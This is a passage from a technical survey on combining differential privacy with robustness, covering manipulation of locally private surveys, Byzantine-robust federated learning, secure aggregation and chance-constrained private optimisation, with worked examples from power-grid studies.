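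Chen and Rakhlin prove that, under technical conditions and up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret lies between T · dec(r₁) and T · dec(r₂). Here r₁ is about 1/√T, and r₂ is larger by a factor that depends on the logarithms of the numbers of possible situations and decisions. With 1,000 situations and 100 decisions, that factor is about 3.4. The lower bound applies even to environments that stay fixed, and the upper bound covers environments that react to the learner.

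Chen and Rakhlin also bound the expected loss of a final decision made after T rounds of learning. Under local DP, the radius grows from about 1/√T to 1/(ε√T), for ε below a constant. At ε = 0.1, 10,000 private observations give the same radius as 100 ordinary ones. The learner must also use a weaker measure of how far apart two situations are under local DP.

More data can offset the noise from local privacy, but contamination can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose two routes have delays on 50% and 52% of days, and an attacker can replace each observation with probability 5%. The attacker can make the observations from the two routes look identical, so no number of rounds will reveal the better route.

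In a linear contextual bandit, the learner sees some features, picks an action and receives a reward that depends linearly on the features. Chen and Rakhlin obtain regret of order √T for this problem under local DP, which is close to the best possible and settles an open question. The average loss per round therefore falls towards zero even under privacy. They analyse local privacy and contamination separately, so their bounds do not give the regret when both apply at once.

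## What theory and tests say when the data stay with many parties

When the data stay on people's phones or in separate hospitals, no single operator can check the records or add the noise. Under local DP, each participant adds noise to its own report. Some participants may be Byzantine, meaning that they can send anything, whether they are broken machines or attackers. Local noise and false reports do more harm together than separately, because the noise that protects honest reports also makes false ones harder to detect.

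### Manipulating a private survey

In the coin-flip survey under local DP with ε = 0.1, each respondent sends the true answer with probability 52.5% and the opposite answer otherwise. The share of "yes" messages is then 47.5% if nobody has the habit in question and 52.5% if everybody does. Since the true share can range from 0% to 100% but the share of "yes" messages moves by only five percentage points, the analyst has to multiply any difference by twenty to recover the true share.

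Dishonest respondents gain from this stretching if they skip the coin flips. Suppose 1% of respondents should answer "no" but want the estimate to rise. If they lie about their answer and then randomise as instructed, they raise it by one percentage point on average, as they would in an ordinary survey. If they simply send "yes" every time, they raise it by 10.5 points. The second attack is stronger by a factor of

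1 / (1 − e^(−ε))

which is 1.6 at ε = 1, 10.5 at ε = 0.1 and about 100 at ε = 0.01. An attack of this size can easily reverse a decision. If an agency opens a clinic in the needier of two districts, where 40% and 45% of people need one, a 1% group of attackers in the first district can raise its figure to about 50% and win the clinic.

Adding respondents does not solve the problem. With 10,000 respondents and ε = 0.1, privacy noise gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the attack is hard to distinguish from that noise. With a million respondents, the standard deviation falls to 1 point, but attackers who make up the same 1% of respondents still shift the estimate by 10.5 points.

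*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proved that this weakness extends beyond coin flips to any local protocol that queries each respondent once. In such a protocol, m attackers among n respondents can cause an error of order m/(εn), on top of the 1/(ε√n) from noise. Questions with many possible answers are more vulnerable. With d possible answers, such as the words in a dictionary, attackers can skew the estimated frequencies by about m√d/(εn) in total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if there are 10,000 words and ε = 1, attackers who make up about 1% of respondents could make the results worthless.

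Operators can limit the damage in two ways. They can choose a protocol that is harder to manipulate, since Cheu and colleagues found that protocols with the same accuracy on honest data differ greatly in how far attackers can skew their results. They can also verify that each device runs the randomising software unaltered, which leaves attackers only the weaker option of lying about their answers.

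Researchers have since attacked local DP protocols for means, key-value data and graphs, most recently in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026). Rankings matter more for decisions, because an agency often only needs to know which option comes first. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) reports that the latest defences work very well against attacks on frequencies but are still insufficient against attacks on rankings.

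### Robust averaging and what noise does to it

Training a model among many participants takes hundreds of rounds. In each round, the server sends out the current model, and each participant computes a gradient on its own data, clips it, adds Gaussian noise and sends it back. The server then combines the noisy gradients and updates the model. If the server takes a plain average, one Byzantine participant can move the average anywhere by sending an enormous vector.

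Robust averaging replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The trimmed mean, for example, sorts the values of each coordinate, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest, where f is the number of Byzantine participants the operator wants to tolerate. But honest participants hold different data, so their updates differ, and an attacker can hide within that spread. An attack called A Little Is Enough does this by sending the honest average shifted by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation, such as 1.5.

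Suppose the honest values of one coordinate average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Attackers who make up a tenth of the participants send 0.85 and pull the plain average down to 0.985. If each honest participant then adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, the attackers can send −2 without standing out, which pulls the average down to 0.7. Trimming a tenth of the values from each end would remove few of the attackers' values. The honest noise partly cancels across participants and rounds, but the attackers push the average in the same direction every time.

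*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) concluded from this conflict that the two protections are practically incompatible for large models. The standard proof that a robust rule works requires the spread of the honest updates to be small compared with the length of the true gradient. Privacy noise adds to that spread in each of the model's d parameters, so the total length of the noise grows with √d. To meet the proof's requirement, either each participant has to average over a batch of examples that also grows with √d, or the share of Byzantine participants has to shrink. For ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, the batch would have to exceed 5,000 examples.

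Guerraoui and colleagues ran their experiments on a much smaller model, a classifier of phishing websites with 69 parameters, trained by 11 participants of whom 5 were Byzantine. With batches of 10, the privacy noise seriously harmed training even without an attack. With batches of 50, training withstood either the noise or the attacks, but not both together. With batches of 500, it withstood both. They therefore describe privacy and Byzantine robustness as antagonistic rather than strictly impossible to combine.

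*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) gives a rougher illustration, using synthetic data on 20 simulated institutions, 5 of them Byzantine. Adding noise before taking a trimmed mean lowered the F1 score for the rarer class from 0.393 to 0.119, where 1 is perfect detection. The noise added little privacy, because the true ε runs into the hundreds. Nayak's formula understates ε because it assumes that one institution in 20 takes part in each round, when all of them do.

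### The three-part bound

The condition that Guerraoui and colleagues used is sufficient for robust training but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still work. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, replaced it with a direct analysis of the final error. They consider n participants with m records each, up to f of them Byzantine, and a server that follows the protocol but may try to read private data from the messages. The guarantee protects single records, and with m = 1 it becomes ordinary local DP. The error is the amount by which the model's loss on the honest participants' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

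d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

The first term is the loss due to privacy, and it remains even when everyone is honest. It falls as n grows because independent noise from many participants partly cancels.

The last term is the error caused by Byzantine participants, and it remains even when nobody adds noise. G measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ. If one hospital's data differ from the rest, the server cannot tell whether that hospital is lying or has unusual patients. More records per hospital do not help, because the difference between hospitals is real, not a sampling error.

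The middle term appears only when both requirements apply. To prove it unavoidable, Allouah and colleagues consider one participant with real data, f participants who report −1, and the rest, who report +1. The server cannot identify the honest participants, so its answer must be accurate for every group of n − f participants that could be the honest one. An accurate answer would therefore reveal the real participant's average more precisely than DP allows.

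The SAFE-DSHB algorithm achieves this error, up to a logarithmic factor, on smooth problems with a single well-defined minimum. Participants send running averages of their noisy gradients, so part of the noise cancels before the server compares them. The server then combines these averages using SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging). For every group of n − f participants, SMEA finds the direction in which the group's averages vary most. It returns the mean of the group for which that largest variance is smallest. This helps because privacy noise is spread evenly over all directions, so its variance in any one direction can stay much smaller than its total variance, which grows with d. For rules such as the coordinate-wise median, the proven bound has an extra factor of d in the middle term.

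The table below applies the formula to two federations, a small one of 20 hospitals with 1,000 records each and a large one of 10,000 phones with 100 records each. Both have ε = 0.1, 1,000 model parameters, a tenth of their participants Byzantine, and G² = 0.1 on a scale where gradients have length at most 1.

| Source of error | 20 hospitals | 10,000 phones |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | 0.005 | 0.001 |
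| Byzantine participants alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both together, with SMEA | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Both together, with a coordinate-wise median | 0.01 | 1 |

The joint term equals the privacy term multiplied by f/d. With SMEA, the joint term is therefore negligible for the hospitals, where f is 2, but as large as the privacy term for the phones, where f is 1,000. With the median, the guarantee is useless for the phones, although training may turn out better in practice than the guarantee implies.

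However, SMEA has to examine every possible group. There are 190 groups for 20 hospitals with 2 attackers, and for the phones the number of groups has about 1,400 digits. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, avoid this search with a filter that repeatedly lowers the weight of the updates that contribute most to the variance along the direction where it is largest. The filter has the same kind of guarantee as SMEA and runs in polynomial time.

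The proof of the lower bound also covers only small values of ε. For the privacy term, ε must be at most 1/(4√(2n·ln(m+1))), which is about 0.015 for the hospitals and 0.0008 for the phones. For the joint term, ε need only be below 1. Like most work on the subject, the analysis also assumes gradients of bounded length. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) introduces an algorithm designed to avoid such strong assumptions.

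Allouah and colleagues tested SAFE-DSHB on the same phishing data, again with 69 parameters. Three of the seven participants were Byzantine and carried out four kinds of attack. Final accuracy was around 80% with a total ε of 1.14 or 0.32, and around 75% with 0.19. The batches held only 25 examples, half the size at which the earlier experiment had failed. Better averaging may explain the improvement, but so may lower noise. In the earlier experiment, Guerraoui and colleagues assumed an ε below 1 for each step, which by their formula requires noise at least 5.3 times the gradient's sensitivity. The later experiment used noise of one to three times the sensitivity and calculated the total ε with tighter privacy accounting. Both experiments measured prediction, so neither shows how much regret the remaining errors would cause in a decision.

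### Error on new data

These bounds concern optimisation error, which measures how well the model fits its training records. The model's performance in use also depends on generalisation error, the difference between its loss on new data and on the training data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found that noise and Byzantine participants do not always reinforce each other's effect on generalisation error.

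They analyse how much the trained model can change when one honest record changes, since a model that depends heavily on single records generalises badly. In the worst attack they construct, the attackers first watch the honest updates to work out whether a particular record is in the data. They then send updates that depend on the answer and that SMEA will accept, so that the model depends strongly on that one record.

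More noise makes the record harder to detect, but it also widens the spread in which false updates can hide. In the low-noise regime (weak privacy), the attackers still have a fair chance of detecting the record, so more noise mainly gives them more room for false updates, and the generalisation error grows in proportion to the noise. In the high-noise regime (strong privacy), detection mostly fails, and the error shrinks towards zero as noise increases. The low-noise regime covers ε of the order of √ln(1/δ) or more. At δ = 10⁻⁵, √ln(1/δ) is 3.4, but the theory does not give the exact turning point.

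Boudou and colleagues tested this with seven participants, usually one of them Byzantine, and 200 records per honest participant. They varied the noise by a factor of 256, which by their formula lowers ε from about 27 to 0.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For simple classifiers on synthetic data and handwritten digits, the generalisation error rose and then fell, as predicted. A small neural network trained on photographs behaved broadly similarly, although the theory does not cover it and the results were harder to interpret.

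The falling generalisation error does not necessarily mean a better model. A model so noisy that it ignores its training data has no generalisation error, because it does equally badly on old and new records. Boudou and colleagues also note that practical privacy budgets usually lie in the low-noise regime, where the conflict persists. They suggest relaxing the assumptions about whom participants can trust.

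### Trusting the server, or one another

If participants trust the server, it can filter their updates before adding noise, then add noise once to the result. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the guarantee covers a participant's whole dataset, the privacy error falls as 1/n² instead of the 1/n of local DP. Byzantine participants still cause a separate error, but they multiply the privacy error by only about 1 + f/n, or 1.1 if a tenth of the participants are Byzantine. Privacy and robustness are then nearly as compatible as they are for a single data holder.

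The best averaging rule also depends on when noise is added. The trimmed mean has a weak guarantee when participants add noise before the server filters. It does well when the server adds noise after filtering, because one honest participant can shift the result by only about 1/n, so little noise is needed. Xiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 participants, 250 of them Byzantine, on two image tasks. Under DP, the trimmed mean was consistently the most accurate of the robust rules they compared.

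Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan's CAFCOR algorithm, which uses their faster filter, requires less trust. Each pair of participants shares a secret random seed and uses it to generate the same noise. One adds the noise to its update and the other subtracts it, so the noise hides each update from the server but cancels in the sum. With n participants, f of them Byzantine, the privacy error is of order (f+1)d/(ε²n²), compared with d/(ε²n) under local DP. For 100 participants, 5 of them Byzantine, the local DP figure is about 17 times as large.

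In a test of that size on handwritten digits, CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. Ordinary training under local DP reached only about 30%. But ε was 27.8, which allows one participant's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of about a trillion. The test therefore shows that the noise cancels as intended, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate under strong privacy.

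### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation hides individual updates with cryptography instead of noise. Participants encrypt their updates so that the server can recover only the total. As a result, the server cannot filter out a false update, even one a thousand times the normal length, because every robust rule described above compares individual updates.

In principle, the participants and the server could compute a robust average without decrypting anything. They rarely do because, as *RoFL* (2021) explains, rules such as the median are not simple sums, and computing them on hidden data takes general-purpose cryptographic methods that are too resource-intensive to use at this scale.

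A less demanding remedy is to limit the length of each update. *RoFL* and *Armadillo* (2025) check that every update is within the limit without revealing the update. *PRECAD* (2021) splits each update between two servers, which jointly check its length although neither can read it. With a limit of 1 and 10,000 participants, 100 attackers can shift the average by at most 0.02 per round.

However, they can do so in every round and in any direction. *Armadillo* cites experiments in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates' lengths almost stopped attacks that rely on inflated updates, but notes that more sophisticated attacks stay within such limits. Catching those requires checking direction as well as length. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) compares each hidden update with one computed from a small trusted dataset, which someone first has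 to collect. *ByzSFL* (2025) combines robust averaging with encrypted updates by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Secure aggregation does not remove the need for noise either. If the server chooses each round's participants carelessly, it can compare the totals from many rounds and infer individual participants' data.

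## Experiments that add privacy noise to constrained optimisation

The theory so far bounds the error of an estimate or a model. When a decision has to satisfy constraints, privacy noise can also make the decision infeasible. Researchers have tested several ways to fix this, mostly in simulations of power grids.

### How an optimal solution reveals its data

The best solution to a linear problem lies on the edge of what its constraints allow, so anyone who knows which constraint is at its limit can often work out a private number from the solution. In *Differentially Private Optimal Power Flow for Distribution Grids*, Dvorkin, Fioretto and colleagues (2020) simulated a 15-node local grid in which one customer used 2.35 MW. When they changed that load to 2.05 or 2.65 MW, the flow on the customer's line matched the new load exactly. Flows and voltages can therefore reveal a factory's production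 pattern or when a household starts charging a car.

In their 2022 paper, Dvorkin and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a problem with one variable:

minimise c·x, subject to ℓ ≤ x ≤ u

Here c is positive and the lower limit ℓ is private. Suppose x is a power plant's output and ℓ is the demand it must meet. The cheapest choice is x = ℓ, so anyone who sees the output learns the demand. The operator could add Laplace noise to ℓ before solving the problem, or to the solution afterwards. Both give ℓ plus noise, which falls below ℓ half the time. Redrawing the noise until the output meets demand weakens the privacy guarantee, because the operator must use ℓ to decide which draws to discard. An attacker who then saw an output of 101 would know that demand was no higher than 101.

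### Making room for the noise

The repair is to aim above the limit, so that the noise rarely carries the output back below it. Laplace noise with scale b falls below −t with probability ½ · e^(−t/b). If the operator accepts a 1% chance of violation, the target has to lie above ℓ by

t = b · ln 50 ≈ 3.9b

The output must also stay below u. In a narrow interval the safest target is the middle, where the total chance of leaving on either side is e^(−(u−ℓ)/(2b)). That chance is at most 1% only if

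u − ℓ ≥ 2b · ln 100 ≈ 9.2b

If the interval is narrower, no solution exists.

Suppose demand is 100 MWh, the plant's capacity is 150 MWh, and the operator wants to hide changes of up to 1 MWh at ε = 1, so that b = 1. The operator then aims for 103.9 MWh and pays 3.9% more on average. This extra cost is a price of robustness against noise that the operator adds on purpose. Lowering the tolerance to 0.1% raises the target to 106.2 MWh. At ε = 0.1, b is 10 and the interval between demand and capacity would have to be 92 MWh wide. It is only 50 MWh, so the operator must accept either more frequent violations or an ε of about 0.18 or higher.

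For problems with many variables, Dvorkin and colleagues make each variable a linear function of the noise:

x̃ = x̄ + Xζ

The vector ζ holds the noise, x̄ is the average solution, and the matrix X sets how far each variable moves in response to the noise. Such a formula is a linear decision rule. The optimiser chooses x̄ and X together:

minimise E[cᵀ(x̄ + Xζ)], subject to Pr[x̄ + Xζ satisfies every constraint] ≥ 1 − η

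The condition on the right is a chance constraint with tolerance η. The operator then draws ζ once and uses the solution that results.

The allowed choices of X depend on what the operator publishes, because the noise in the published quantity must not depend on the data. To publish the whole solution, the operator must set X to the identity matrix, so that each variable gets its own noise. To publish only the total cost, the operator just needs cᵀX = 1. The cost then changes by the amount of the noise, and the optimiser can choose how to spread the changes over the variables. If the problem contains an equation, such as supply equals demand, the changes must also cancel out in that equation.

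Suppose two plants produce power at $10 and $30 per MWh and must supply 100 MWh between them. Without noise, the cheaper plant supplies everything for $1,000. Shifting 1 MWh to the expensive plant raises the cost by $20 without changing the total supply. Shifting output back lowers the cost, but this is possible only if the expensive plant is already running. To hide a 1 MWh change in demand at ε = 1, the noise added to the cost needs a scale of $30, the price of 1 MWh from the expensive plant. If we accept a 1% chance that the noise requires a larger cost reduction than the plants can make, the expensive plant must supply 5.9 MWh on average, which raises the cost by $117, or 11.7%. If demand were 1,000 MWh, the same $117 would be only 1.2%.

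Optimisers can handle the chance constraint in two ways. If the noise is normal and there is a single linear constraint, the optimiser can tighten the limit by a multiple of the noise's standard deviation (2.33 for a 1% tolerance). To control all constraints jointly, it can draw samples of the noise, take the smallest box that contains them and require the solution to be feasible at every corner. With one noise variable, a 1% tolerance and 90% confidence, 523 samples are enough. The number of corners doubles with each additional noise variable, so 30 variables give about a billion corners.

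### Where the privacy proof needs care

The proof follows the one for the ordinary Laplace mechanism. Suppose the operator publishes x̄ + ζ. The probability density of an output y is proportional to e^(−ε·‖y − x̄‖₁/Δ₁), where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences. Let x̄ and x̄′ be the average solutions for two neighbouring datasets. By the triangle inequality, the ratio of the two densities at y is at most

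e^(ε·‖x̄ − x̄′‖₁/Δ₁) ≤ e^ε

The last step requires Δ₁ to be the sensitivity of the average solution x̄. Where no formula is available, Dvorkin and colleagues estimate the sensitivity by solving the original problem, without the chance constraint, on sampled pairs of datasets. The solution to that problem may be less sensitive than x̄, as it is in the one-variable problem. There, if the interval is 9.3b wide, a small rise in ℓ moves x̄ by about 2.2 times as much, because the target also has to move further from the lower limit as the interval shrinks.

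The gap may be large in one of their tests, which uses a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a line. Adding ordinary noise to the finished classifier reduces its accuracy from 99.4% to 51.2%, while the chance-constrained version reaches 97.6%. It does this by raising one of the weights from 13.5 to 1,045 while the amount of noise stays the same. If a change in the records now moves the weights by a proportionally larger amount, the true ε is closer to 77 than to the stated 1. The sampling also weakens the guarantee, because the estimate from the 99 pairs used here covers 90% of pairs with 90% confidence, whereas DP must hold for every pair.

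### The power-dispatch tests

The main tests avoid sampling because the sensitivity has a simple upper bound, the protected change in demand multiplied by the price of the most expensive generator. Dvorkin and colleagues used five standard test grids with 5 to 89 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They published the total cost of the cheapest schedule at ε = 1 and drew the noise 1,000 times. The guarantee covers a change of 1, 3 or 10 MWh in the demand at any one bus. Larger changes get weaker protection. If the protected change is 10 MWh, a change of 30 MWh is protected only at ε = 3.

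With standard noise on the demands or on the cost, between 48% and 68% of the results were infeasible. The average loss was at most 0.6%, but this figure is misleading because costs below the true minimum offset costs above it. With the chance constraint and a 1% tolerance, at most 0.5% of results were infeasible, at the following average losses:

| Grid | 1 MWh protected | 3 MWh | 10 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
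| 5 buses | 1.07% | 7.00% | 12.10% |
| 14 buses | 7.10% | 25.20% | no solution |
| 24 buses | 1.70% | 5.10% | 17.10% |
| 57 buses | 0.70% | 2.20% | 6.70% |
| 89 buses | 0.30% | 0.80% | 2.50% |

On the three largest grids, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the protected change, as it does in the one-variable problem. The loss on the 89-bus grid is probably so small because a fixed number of megawatt-hours is a small part of that grid's total demand. On the 14-bus grid, hiding a 10 MWh change requires more margin than the generator and line limits allow.

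An infeasible result in this test means that no permitted schedule can achieve the published cost. It does not mean a power cut. An operator could run the cheapest schedule and publish a noisy cost, and would lose only the accuracy of the published figure. The losses in the table are worth accepting only if the published cost has to match a schedule that the operator runs.

In the distribution-grid study, the operator runs the noisy schedule. Dvorkin and colleagues added noise to the flow on each line to hide changes of up to 10% in a customer's load. With standard noise, no feasible schedule existed in 52.1% of draws when they protected one customer, 87.0% when they protected two and 100% when they protected five. With chance constraints, the share was 0.1% for one customer and 3.3% for all 14, at an average loss of 8.1%. But the privacy was weak because, although they set ε close to 1,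 they set δ to 1/14, which is far too large for 14 customers. By the usual formula, lowering δ to 10⁻⁵ would double the noise.

Noise also builds up along the grid, because the line next to the substation carries the fluctuations of every line beyond it. That line's flow varied with a standard deviation of 2.68 MW, although 0.48 MW would have been enough for privacy. Dvorkin and colleagues reduced the total standard deviation from 19.1 to 7.1 MW by adding noise to only eight of the 14 lines and letting the generators pass it on. This raised the average loss from 8.1% to 16.0% and the share of infeasible results from 3.3% to 5.5%.

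### How many numbers the operator publishes

Noise is much easier to accommodate in a single total than in a long list of outputs. *Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Feasibility Guarantees* (Dvorkin, Fioretto and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the general method, reports experiments that published the power supplied at 30% of the nodes in grids of different sizes. Standard noise made 18% of results infeasible on a 5-bus grid and 99.99% on a 118-bus grid. When sums over groups of nodes were published for the 118-bus grid instead, standard noise caused no violations with one sum but made 60% of results infeasible with nine.

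In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on whether the chance constraints applied separately or jointly. If each constraint may fail 2.5% of the time, a grid with hundreds of constraints will break at least one of them more often than that. On the 118-bus grid, at least one constraint failed 14% of the time, and the average loss was 2.5%. A joint constraint, which requires all of them to hold together at least 97.5% of the time, lowered the failure rate to 1.5% but raised the average loss to 4.9%. For the nine sums, moving from separate to joint constraints raised the loss from 2.4% to 13.4%.

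The repair can add little error when the constraints leave enough room. Dvorkin and colleagues fitted curves that relate wind speed to the output of six turbine models, with the constraint that output must rise with wind speed. Standard noise broke the constraint in up to 40% of draws. Chance constraints reduced this to at most 0.8% and increased the fitting error by no more than 9% over standard noise. These curves depend on a sampled sensitivity, so the question about the privacy proof applies to them too.

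### A fixed or a random loss

In the distribution-grid study, the loss averaged 8.1% over all draws but 20.7% over the worst tenth. An operator who cannot tolerate such losses can set the optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the average cost and the average cost over the worst cases (the conditional value-at-risk). With enough weight on the worst cases, the loss is 14.4% in every draw, so the operator accepts a higher average loss to avoid the largest ones.

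This works because the operator publishes the flows but not the cost. The flows still vary at random, while the generators adjust so that their changes in cost cancel out. If the operator published the total cost, cancelling those changes would remove the noise that protects the data.

Making the loss the same in every case sometimes raises the average only slightly. On the 24-bus grid, Dvorkin and colleagues published the combined output of a random half of the generators and hid changes of 25 MWh. The loss averaged 4.90% overall and 8.06% in the worst twentieth of cases, compared with 5.54% when it was fixed. An operator who dispatches power every hour might still prefer the lower average, since good and bad draws even out over time. But repeated releases also weaken the privacy guarantee. In the simplest accounting, 24 hourly releases at ε = 1 protect a change that lasts all day only at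 ε = 24.

### Repairing the data instead of the decision

Operators sometimes want to publish the problem itself, for example so that researchers can test software on a realistic grid. In *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation*, Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck (2019) add Laplace noise to the electrical properties of the lines. The noisy grid often has no feasible power flow, so they solve a second optimisation problem to find the line properties closest to the noisy ones that allow a feasible flow at a cost within a chosen percentage of the original. This repair uses only the noisy data and the original cost, which they assume is already public, so it is post-processing and keeps the privacy guarantee.

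The resulting schedule works on the published grid, but not necessarily on the real one. That is good enough for testing software but not for running the network. Such repairs can also bias the published figures, which matters when those figures determine public funding.

### Guaranteeing every constraint or giving up a few

A small chance of violation may still be unacceptable, for instance if a constraint protects people from injury. Benvenuti, Bialy and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Linear Programming*, guarantee that the solution satisfies every original constraint. In contrast, Ene, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Positive Linear Programs with Differential Privacy*, let a limited number of constraints fail. The methods differ in what they hide:

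| | Chance constraints | Benvenuti and colleagues | Ene and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays hidden | A limited change in the private data | One record, within public bounds | One entire constraint |
| Constraints | All hold with a chosen probability | All hold every time | All but a limited number hold approximately |
| What the method needs | Enough room inside the limits | A plan that is feasible for every possible dataset | Far more constraints than the number that may fail |

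Benvenuti and colleagues consider problems of the form "maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0", in which A, b and c may all depend on private records. They use Laplace noise cut off at ±s and shift it so that it can only tighten the constraints. The noise lowers each limit in b and raises each private coefficient in A by between 0 and 2s, with a different s for A and b. Since x is never negative, larger coefficients use up more of each limit. Any solution to the tightened problem therefore satisfies the original constraints. The coefficients in c do not affect feasibility, so they receive ordinary Laplace noise.

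For a single limit with sensitivity Δ, the cut-off is

s = (Δ/ε) · ln((e^ε − 1)/δ + 1)

The parameter δ has to be positive because the noise is cut off at both ends. An output near one end may be possible for one dataset and impossible for its neighbour, and δ bounds the probability of such an output. If one record can change an advertiser's budget by $1,000, then at ε = 1 the method lowers the budget by $2,900 on average when δ = 0.1 and by $12,000 when δ = 10⁻⁵.

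The tightened problem must also have a solution. Benvenuti and colleagues therefore assume that at least one plan satisfies the constraints for every possible dataset, and they never tighten a number beyond the worst value that public information allows. The assumption holds in advertising, because showing no advertisements stays within every budget. It fails for the balance between power supply and demand, because no single schedule can match every possible demand.

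One experiment tested the method on a simulated website that sells space on ten groups of pages to five advertisers, whose prices and budgets are confidential. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 2, the website lost about 20% of its revenue but never exceeded an advertiser's budget. An older method by Hsu and colleagues violated up to 51% of the constraints at ε = 0.25. Another method, which protects the budgets in the constraints but not the prices, lost only 0.5% of revenue at ε = 2, so almost all of the 20% loss came from protecting those prices.

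This may be because of how the cut-off is calculated. Prices range from 0 to 1. If one record can change a price by that full range, the method adds about 13 to each price in the constraints before capping it at the public maximum of 1, so nearly every price ends up at 1. A planner could get almost the same constraints without any noise by ignoring the records and assuming the highest possible prices.

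Ene and colleagues hide more information, since two neighbouring datasets may differ in one person's entire constraint and need not have a feasible solution in common. For example, a supplier might set the prices of a few goods for a large population, with each person's needs forming one constraint. Adding one person's constraint could make a feasible problem infeasible, so a private solver cannot promise to satisfy everyone.

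The solver builds a plan in small steps. It gives each constraint a weight that grows as the plan approaches or exceeds the limit, and caps every weight at 1/s. It then chooses which variable to increase at random, favouring the better options. The cap limits how much one person's constraint can influence the plan. It also prevents the solver from concentrating on a few badly violated constraints, which is why up to s constraints may fail.

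The solver satisfies the remaining constraints to within a fraction τ. For problems without negative coefficients in which all constraints are upper limits, or all are lower limits, Ene and colleagues prove two bounds on s. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

(a · OPT)^1.5 / (τ²ε) and d^1.5 / (τ^3.5 · ε)

where a is the largest coefficient, OPT the best objective value and d the number of variables. With ten variables, τ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the second bound allows about 100,000 failures. That is 1% of a population of ten million, but it guarantees nothing in a town of 50,000.

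Earlier work by the same group had achieved a bound of about d²/ε for approximate solutions, which is only 100 failures in this example. The new bound based on d is better only when d exceeds τ⁻⁷, which is ten million variables at τ = 0.1. The bound based on OPT is more useful. With 1,000 variables, a = 1 and OPT = 10, it allows about 3,200 failures, compared with a million under the older bound.

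### Designing the noise by robust optimisation

All these methods start from a standard noise distribution and adapt the decision to it. Selvi, Liu and Wiesemann (2024), in *Differential Privacy via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let an optimiser choose the distribution itself. For a single published number with sensitivity Δ, they solve

minimise E[loss(noise)], subject to Pr[noise ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[noise + φ ∈ A] + δ

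for every shift φ between −Δ and Δ and every set A of possible values. Distributionally robust optimisation normally looks for a decision that holds up under every probability distribution in some set. Here the distribution is the decision, and the privacy condition has to hold for every shift and every set, of which there are infinitely many. The method makes the problem manageable as follows:

1. Divide the possible noise values into narrow bins and assume a constant density within each bin.
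2. Find the best distribution subject to only a few of the privacy conditions.
3. Find the condition that this distribution violates most. For each shift, the worst set consists of the bins whose probability is more than e^ε times that of the shifted distribution.
4. Add this condition and solve again, until the distribution violates none.

A companion problem gives a lower bound on the loss that any noise distribution must cause, so the operator knows how close the result is to the best possible. In the tests, solving for one distribution took at most 2.2 seconds.

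Selvi and colleagues illustrate the gain with the average salary of 194 researchers with doctorates, whose monthly pay lies between 120,000 and 190,000 rupees. One person can change the average by about 361 rupees. At ε = 1, the noise has the following standard deviations:

| Noise | δ | Standard deviation (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0 | 510 |
| Normal, usual formula | 0.2 | 689 |
| Normal, smallest variance that satisfies DP | 0.2 | 301 |
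| Laplace with a cut-off | 0.2 | 273 |
| Optimised | 0.2 | 258 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing well among known mechanisms, and optimisation removes only another 6%. A δ of 0.2 is also far too large for real use. At very strong privacy, with ε and δ both at 0.005, there is little left to gain because the best standard noise is already within 2% of the theoretical limit.

The optimised distributions have unexpected shapes, and in some of them a larger error is more likely than a smaller one. If errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, the best noise is asymmetric. An operator for whom a shortage is worse than a surplus could therefore build that preference into the noise. But the method covers one published number at a time, and its loss depends only on the size and direction of the noise. It doesn't account for the constraints of a larger decision problem.

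Selvi and colleagues also tested the optimised noise in naive Bayes classifiers, which predict from counts and averages, on 13 public datasets at ε = 1 and δ = 0.1. On census records of about 45,000 adults, the error on new cases was 38.8% with Gaussian noise set by the usual formula, 21.8% with cut-off Laplace noise, 20.6% with optimised noise and 17.5% without privacy. Across the 13 datasets, optimised noise closed between 1% and 44% of the gap between cut-off Laplace noise and no privacy. For logistic regression on the same census data, it reduced the error by only 0.02 percentage points.

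## Experiments that attack forecasts and learned solvers

The power-dispatch tests used random noise whose distribution the operator knew. An attacker instead looks for the most harmful change, and conditions can also shift in ways nobody specified in advance. So far, researchers have used benchmark problems and simulated power grids to measure the damage to learned solvers and to forecasts that feed an optimiser.

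### Decision-focused learning under attack

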